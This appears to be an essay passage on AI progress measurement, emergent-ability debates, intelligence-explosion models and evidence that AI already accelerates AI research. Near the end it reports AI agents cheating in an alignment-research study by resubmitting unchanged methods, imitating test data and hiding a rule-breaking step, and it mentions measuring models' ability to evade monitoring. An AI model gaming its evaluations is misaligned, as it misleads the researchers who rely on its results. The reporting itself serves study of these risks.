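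Tests can create or hide jumps just as definitions can. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was two- and three-digit arithmetic. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many readers took such curves as evidence that new abilities could appear without warning.

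*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) points out that the usual scoring gave no credit unless every digit of an answer was right. When the researchers instead counted the wrong digits, the same models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. The researchers also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

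They did not claim that language models can have no emergent abilities, and later work still found jumps in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit.

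Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed that a jump in performance can also have a gradual cause. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a small network to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. It first memorised the examples and failed on new ones, then quite suddenly got new ones right. The mechanism for the general method had been developing steadily inside the network for some time before that. The jump in performance was real, but someone who knew what to measure could have predicted it.

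A smooth curve may also leave out what people care about. The LessWrong post *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a reaction to the mirage paper, quotes a complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score for predicting a standard sample of text. That score had improved as expected, but few people had expected a model with such a score to write passable essays.

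### Small gains on long tasks

A simple calculation shows how steady progress can look sudden. Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Suppose also that each new generation makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
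|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 97.5% | 78% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 98.75% | 88% | 28% | under 0.01% |
| 99.4% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 99.7% | 97% | 73% | 4% |

From the second generation to the fifth, accuracy per step rises by less than five percentage points, but the success rate on 100-step tasks rises from almost zero to more than half. Someone who tested only 1,000-step tasks would have seen no successes in the first four generations and might have concluded that the approach was hopeless.

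The rise on long tasks is real, since a customer who pays only for a finished job gets almost nothing from the second generation and a great deal from the fifth. However, the assumption that one mistake ruins the whole task is often too strict. An agent that catches and corrects half of its own mistakes does as well as the next generation in the table.

The right score depends on who else is working on the task. A person who supervises a 100-step project has to repair about ten mistakes with the first generation, five with the second, and two or three with the third, so the AI gradually becomes more useful to them. If the AI has to finish alone, it is useless for several generations and then quickly becomes valuable. The same series of systems could therefore look gradual in indirect self-improvement, where people correct the AI's mistakes, and sudden in direct self-improvement, where the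 AI works alone.

### ARC-AGI-3

AI scores on a recent test, ARC-AGI-3, rose from almost zero to full marks in eight months. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. It belongs to a series begun by François Chollet. In 2017 Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the leading models scored under 1%.

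In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI.

Some of the steepness comes from how ARC-AGI-3 is scored. The benchmark divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the AI makes, then squares the result. An AI that finishes every level scores 1% if it makes ten times as many moves as a person, 4% if it makes five times as many, 25% if it makes twice as many, and about 69% if it makes a fifth more. An AI that steadily reduced its wasted moves would therefore make small gains at first and very large ones later. A score under 1% also doesn't distinguish between a model that cannot play and one that plays badly.

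The gap between 70.3% and 100% has a different source, since the model was the same in both cases. If "human level" on this test means full marks, Astra reached it with one setup and missed it by almost 30 points with the other. Whether the model with two different setups counts as one AI or two again depends on the definition. For a laboratory that can change the setup freely, the higher score is probably the better guide to what the model can contribute.

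The result from March was good evidence that models could not yet handle unfamiliar games as people do, but it gave little indication of how long that would last. Sceptics about bootstrapping often cite a task that AI fails completely, but if the test is all-or-nothing or steeply scored, AI may still be only a few generations from passing it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed replacing such tests with a continuous measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the tokens that really came next, then

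loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and they usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the latest models. Pachocki links certain loss levels to new abilities. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives GPT-4's loss as about 0.91, the level at which models began to benefit from reasoning step by step in writing. Below 0.8, Pachocki saw the "emergence of transformative capabilities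 in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

These look like causal thresholds on a smooth scale, but OpenAI located them only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where. The scale also missed much of the models' improvement. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. After GPT-5.2, the curve fell steeply again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

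Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is an awkward measure of human-level ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) tested people on this task and found them worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines overtook people years before anyone would have called them strong AI.

*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman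 did not say where the first limit should be.

Such a limit would be a definitional threshold at which companies had agreed to stop, much as Anthropic's safety policy attaches duties to its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Like a speed limit, it could be useful even if AI's behavior didn't change at that point, provided that companies could reliably measure whether they had reached it.

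Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that pretraining loss works well enough as a shared measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the two companies' curves can be compared only in shape, since each company uses its own data and units. Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability.

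A falling limit on loss could even block a less capable model before a more capable one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the more capable o3 yet scored only 137, so the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also expects that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside and would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend.

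Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that perplexity would be easy to manipulate. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on perplexity would do some good alongside other measures.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He scored models that anyone can download on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as among the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap could at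 most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss but add measures of what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these comes closest to a(I), and a laboratory can estimate it without deciding whether its models are strong AI.

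## When a gradual rise contains a tipping point

AI can contribute a little more to AI research every year, with no jump in its abilities, and still reach a point where progress begins to sustain itself. A better AI may find another improvement, which may help it find a third. As with knowledge passed from one generation to the next, the outcome depends on the feedback multiplier, which is the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before. The total gain approaches a limit if the multiplier is below one, but if it is above one, the gains grow until something brings the multiplier down.

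Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler gains 20% in speed on its first pass and 3% on its second, which is a multiplier of 0.15. At that rate the third pass would add less than half a percent, and the program would end up about 24% faster than it began, however many passes it made. The table compares it with other programs that also start with a gain of 20%.

| Multiplier | Speed after 5 rounds | Speed after 20 rounds | Speed in the end |
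|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.1 times | 5.3 times | 6.7 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 38 times | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.0 times | About 6,000 times | No limit |

After five rounds the last three programs look much alike, so someone who watched only the early rounds could easily misjudge which of them would stall. A rise in the multiplier from 0.95 to 1.05 would not show up as a jump in ability either, although it would change everything that followed. (An AI's break-even point and von Neumann's critical size are thresholds of the same general kind.)

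In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares the compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. His savings grow exponentially only if he keeps reinvesting the interest. Yudkowsky thought chip engineers were more like the man with one bond. In his thought experiment about Intel, he guessed that engineers would take 19 months to double the power of chips with 1998 computers and 17 months with 2018 computers, instead of 18. A commenter replied that nobody could design modern chips without simulations too large for 1998 computers, so Yudkowsky may have underestimated the effect of the computers.

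If the engineers' own minds ran on the chips they designed, however, they would think twice as fast after the first 18 months. The next doubling would then take nine months and the one after that four and a half, so the infinite series of doublings would take three years in total. Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration, not a forecast. Hanson objected in the comments that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without accelerating growth. The programs in the table's first two rows support his point, since they improve themselves and still level off.

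### The comparison with a nuclear pile

Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The feedback multiplier, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear pile from layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer raised k slightly, and no layer differed much from the one below it. On 2 December the team pulled out a control rod until k reached about 1.0006, and the reaction began to double roughly every two minutes.

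At a k of 0.9994, a stray neutron would have set off about 1,700 fissions on average before the chain died out. At 1.0006, about a tenth of a percent higher, the reaction would have kept growing until somebody put the rod back.

The pile shows how a smooth scale can contain a causal threshold, but it is a poor guide to how AI would behave past one. Fermi's reaction used up so little uranium that k hardly changed while it ran. In research, each discovery leaves fewer to make, which may push the multiplier back below one. The multiplier can also rise as AI becomes able to do more kinds of research.

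How fast a reaction grows depends on the time between one fission and the next as well as on k. The reaction in Fermi's pile took minutes to double only because a small fraction of neutrons emerge seconds late. In AI research, the delay includes experiments and training runs, which can last for months. An AI with a multiplier of 1.1 and a year between rounds would be past the tipping point but would still take several years to become three times as capable.

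A pile below the threshold can still amplify a steady outside source of neutrons. If k is 0.9, the pile produces ten times as many fissions as the source sets off directly. Human researchers are a similar outside source of improvements to AI. At a multiplier of 0.9, each improvement they make would lead to ten times as much total progress as the improvement alone, even though the AI's progress would stall without them.

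### When AI does part of the research

AI takes over research one task at a time, so how much it speeds up the whole depends on the tasks it cannot yet do. Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to teams of agents, also gives the speedup from partial automation. The speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/n), where p is the share of the work AI does and n is its speed as a multiple of human speed. If half of a 100-day project is coding, an AI that codes ten times as fast as people cuts the total to 55 days.

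| Share of work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

In the last column, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles it, from 50 times to 100 times, because it halves the work left for people. The last tasks matter most because by then they take up nearly all the time.

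Full automation can therefore look like a threshold even if AI has been taking over tasks at a steady pace. A laboratory whose AI does 99% of the work almost instantly is still only 100 times as fast as before, and automating the last 1% removes that limit. But the effect is large only if AI is far faster than people. If AI is ten times as fast, automating the last 1% raises the speed of research from 9.2 to 10 times what it was without AI.

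In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single persistent bottleneck is enough to slow an intelligence explosion. Like Lambert's forecast, his argument depends on AI not taking over the remaining work as it improves.

The formula also assumes that every task is indispensable, though a laboratory short of good ideas can sometimes make up for it by testing more mediocre ones. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one thing can replace another. At zero, replacement is impossible, and the formula's limits apply exactly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a value of 0.61 for research tasks, taken from an earlier economic model. In his equations, unlimited AI labour could then multiply research output by at most about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks, and by at most about 370 when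 it can do 90%. The last few tasks may therefore hold research back much less than Amdahl's law suggests.

### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI that does all the work of improving AI software. They hold the number of chips fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software. Full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

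Their simplest model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AIs. Those two write papers until the software doubles in efficiency again, and so on. The outcome depends on how many papers each new doubling takes.

| AIs at work | Papers needed if they triple each time | Time taken | Papers needed if they rise by half each time | Time taken |
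|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, it gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and in theory all later doublings happen within eight months of the start. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

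Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and at 3, each takes 37% less.

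Progress can be fast even when r is low. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months, although progress slows throughout.

### What the estimates show

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects several such estimates. For the efficiency of running programs, r was about 0.8 in computer chess and 1.1 in linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. For the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, it was about 1.4. For AI software as a whole, the paper cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r were 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and if it were 3.6,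 each would take about 60% as long.

In a paper they describe as a rough research note, three people judge that software alone has about a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress once AI has fully automated the research, if people do nothing to slow it down. They put the chance at about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and about 90% if robots build the chip factories as well.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated how much AI could accelerate progress. Its paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Forethought describes the underlying model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

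Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI must do all the research first. In his model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but an explosion is still possible if AI can do a large enough share of the research tasks, fast enough, while also getting more done on them with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve because the work that only people can do eventually limits the gains from efficiency, and a fixed number of chips has to be spread over all the tasks AI takes on.

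Each requirement has its own returns, which must exceed one. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while research staff have grown about 2.4 times. This gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above one. For the share of tasks, he uses measurements by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, of the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every four months. He calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After he removes the part of this progress that came from extra computing power, the returns are 3.45.

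Both requirements held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew their inputs from the range of published evidence. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. So an AI that could do almost every research task, but at great expense, might be further from the tipping point than a cheaper AI that could do fewer tasks.

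Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which makes research more productive, which yields better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of these links, so one weak link can keep the loop below the threshold.

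Using data available in September 2026, they calculated that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that each point gained since early 2025 had raised productivity by about 9%. This estimate relied on engineers' reports of their own speed-up, and they thought it was very likely too high. On these figures, AI had not reached the tipping point, but the effect of each additional index point seemed to be growing. They also pointed out that Good was wrong to call an explosion unquestionable once machines can design machines, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent it.

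### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Most of these estimates concern how much thinking is available, but AI research also requires experiments, which need computing power. A million AI researchers sharing one small data centre might spend most of their time waiting for results. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model but acknowledges that they may be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

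Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, or how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, researchers with a fixed number of chips can compensate for that limit by designing experiments more carefully and running only the most promising. If it is low, they soon run out of useful things to do between experiments.

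Suppose thinking and chips start out equally important to a laboratory's research, and AI increases its supply of thinking a thousandfold while its chips stay the same. At an elasticity of zero, the extra thinking adds nothing. At 0.5, the laboratory's effective research effort only doubles, and even an infinite supply of thinking would not raise it further. At 1, research effort rises about 32 times, and at 2, about 266 times.

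Below an elasticity of 1, there is always a ceiling. Progress can accelerate under that ceiling only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a constant research effort produces ever faster growth. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Above 1, there is no ceiling, and the outcome depends on returns to research.

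One estimate of the elasticity comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. A company that can easily replace one with the other should respond by using far more computing power per researcher, and these companies did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which is well within the range that allows an explosion.

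However, the companies may have bought more computing power because larger models need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. The elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore suggest either that thinking replaces computing power easily or that it can't replace it at all, depending on how one counts experiments.

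Neither figure deserves much confidence. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

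Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck objection that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to grow with the largest models. A better algorithm makes both the experiments and the largest models more effective, so a company can still run only as many full-size tests as before. Learning more from small tests is a more promising reply. Predicting results from experiments a thousandth of the size is a one-time gain and does not remove the limit, but if AI kept getting better at such predictions, the limit would keep rising.

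There is some evidence that chips also matter in another way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss findings that many past improvements in algorithms had their full effect only in larger training runs. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent methods but lack the chips to exploit them.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objection

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a series of machines, each more intelligent than its designer. But even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 73rd will be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first designers. If the gains instead shrink by a tenth each generation (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level.

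To rule out the second series, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, which ties gains in design ability to gains in intelligence. If the thesis holds, each 10% gain leads to at least another 10% gain, so the feedback multiplier never falls below one. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person and argues that, even among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability separates someone who can design a computer from someone who can design nothing of importance.

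Thorstad finds this evidence far too thin. It concerns one moment at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it gives little indication of whether gains would stay proportionate through dozens of later generations. Thorstad adds that using Turing as an example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

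Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and the rest are deeper and more wary. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in power from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18. He thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas rather than from who is doing the research.

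The history of chips can also support the other side. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold, or about four doublings, to keep progress steady. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times. This is roughly five doublings for each doubling of research effort, which matches the r of about 5 that Davidson and colleagues report for chip technology. So the returns to research stayed far above the tipping point even though ideas became much harder to find.

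Diminishing returns therefore show that progress isn't easy, but they don't rule out acceleration. Eth and Davidson include them in their model. Thorstad recognises that many defenders of an intelligence explosion do this, but replies that even slowly diminishing returns become a serious obstacle over many rounds of self-improvement. Davidson and colleagues largely agree. They expect r to fall below one eventually, so any period of acceleration would be only the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

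Both sides use world population as an example, and it shows how such a curve can mislead. Davidson and colleagues point out that population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people meant more inventors as well as more farmers, so each doubling came sooner than the last. Thorstad recalls that a famous model from 1960 extended this pattern and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Growth did accelerate for centuries, but it has been slowing for decades, for reasons that the earlier curve did not show.

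### Where the tipping point could lie

A smooth rise contains a tipping point if the feedback multiplier goes above one. For a software explosion, this requires returns to research above one and enough computing power for experiments. People's share of the work must also either fall to zero or shrink quickly enough. None of these conditions is stated in terms of human-level intelligence, and the evidence leaves open whether they will be met.

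The tipping point could come earlier. In the formula for partial automation, an AI that works almost instantly makes research 15% faster each time it cuts the share of work left for people by about 13%, for example from 80% to 70% or from 10% to 8.7%. If each point on the capability index had this effect, AI would meet the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, whether people still did most of the research or hardly any. They also think acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as writing efficient code. A system could then be past the tipping point for improving algorithms and still be worse than most people at much ordinary work.

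An early acceleration might not last. Suppose a training program has two parts that each take half the running time, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that part instantaneous, the program runs only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts", and expect AI to go through them because it will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

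The tipping point could also come after AI reaches human level. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI able to do all AI research will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Such a system would count as strong AI by most definitions, but it might speed up research very little until its successors needed less computation.

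AI could reach human level without a tipping point, because people can keep making the improvements that AI can't make itself. Thorstad's objections concern a much larger advance, to machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know.

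## Whether AI below human level already speeds up AI research

In 2007 Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Hall passed on an explanation from a colleague, Lou Steinberg, that a useful request for a program is much shorter than the program, and that filling in the gaps can take any kind of knowledge about the world. Someone who orders a payroll system does not explain what a month is, or that people dislike being paid late.

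Large language models picked up much of that knowledge from text, and AI became good at programming before it could match people across the range of intellectual work. Anthropic's Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code until February 2025, when it released the programming agent Claude Code. In May 2026 they wrote more than four fifths of it. In early 2025 the models could complete programming tasks that took an engineer a little under an hour. By mid-2026 they could complete tasks that took more than a working day, while people still drove most trucks.

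Programming is a large part of AI research, so this development allows a direct test of the catch-22 in its ability form. If AI contributes nothing below human level, as only the strict catch-22 predicts, then a(I) in the equation dI/dt = h + a(I) is zero, and a laboratory full of coding agents should progress no faster than it would without them. If the contribution rises by degrees, AI should first make small improvements under supervision and then larger ones, while people do the rest. Hall and Yudkowsky expected a threshold at a higher level of ability, but some help from weaker systems would not have surprised either of them.

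### Research that a computer can score

The clearest early case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best. One proposed change to how Google spreads work across its data centres saved 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Another sped up matrix multiplication enough to make Gemini's training 1% faster.

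AlphaEvolve therefore improved the process that produces the models it runs on. The improvement was small, about one day in a 100-day training run, and finishing a day sooner is unlikely to help the next model find another 1% saving. But the strict catch-22 rules out any such improvement, so even a small one contradicts it.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, ran a similar test on a smaller scale. He had built a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and spent months cutting its training time to just over two hours. In March 2026 he handed the job to an AI agent. The agent cut the time to 1 hour 48 minutes after two days and 1 hour 39 minutes after another five, 18% less than Karpathy had managed. It chose better starting values and let the model attend to a longer stretch of text. Karpathy had missed these changes, though they weren't especially new. The gains slowed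 from about six minutes a day to about two, and the agent was improving a much weaker model than itself.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a more open-ended job: finding training methods to reduce ten alignment failures. These are ways in which models don't behave as people intend, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes, or giving in to tricks that get around safety rules. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

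Two of the rules matter for bootstrapping. The agents could not train the small model on their own answers or those of any stronger model, so they had to find a method that worked instead of passing on their own good behaviour. They also never saw the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on several tests, so a method that brought no improvement on even one test scored zero.

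The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and still worked on tests the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

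The comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so agents can search widely.

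The researchers also found and excluded cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the trained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Published methods for this stage of training use roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many examples, although they aim at much more than these ten failures. This experiment is closer to the bootstrapping problem than the work on small models, because one commercial model helped produce another.

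### Research that people have to judge

AlphaEvolve, Karpathy's agent and the alignment agents all had a number to improve, such as a program's speed. An agent that can check its own results against such a number can make hundreds of attempts without help. Much of research has no such number, and AI does worse at it.

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

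That last fault would do the most damage in a self-improvement loop, because a system that prefers its own work to something better cannot reliably tell which of its changes are improvements. Recognising an improvement was one of the two abilities Minsky asked for in 1966. An automatic score can be used to judge the changes instead, but someone has to choose the score.

Epoch's test is a poor guide to whether AI is useful, though. AI that never quite meets the test's standard can still save researchers a lot of time. Epoch's work is also mostly data analysis and writing rather than training models. The test does establish that the best models of late 2026 were still below human level at ordinary research jobs. Any speed-up they brought to AI research therefore came from systems that, according to the second sentence of the puzzle, cannot provide one.

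According to Scientific American, people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as real progress. By mid-2026, AI was already starting to take over experiment design. A researcher could give a leading model a rough idea for saving computation and get back a designed experiment, results from a small model, and a plan for trying it at full scale. AI could build small models alone and large ones with human help, but it could not build its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of a system that could do so, "We are not there yet".

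### From faster tasks to faster research

The time AI saves is hard to measure. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

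The programmers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from the tools of early 2025, and they lost time checking and correcting the output. This result was the best evidence sceptics had, because it suggested that AI could write a great deal of code in a laboratory without speeding anyone up.

It did not hold for long. METR (2026) found signs that newer tools were speeding programmers up, but by then the method had become unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Suppose that AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the programmer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, to avoid doing them by hand, the trial will find no effect, even though AI would save a quarter of the total time.

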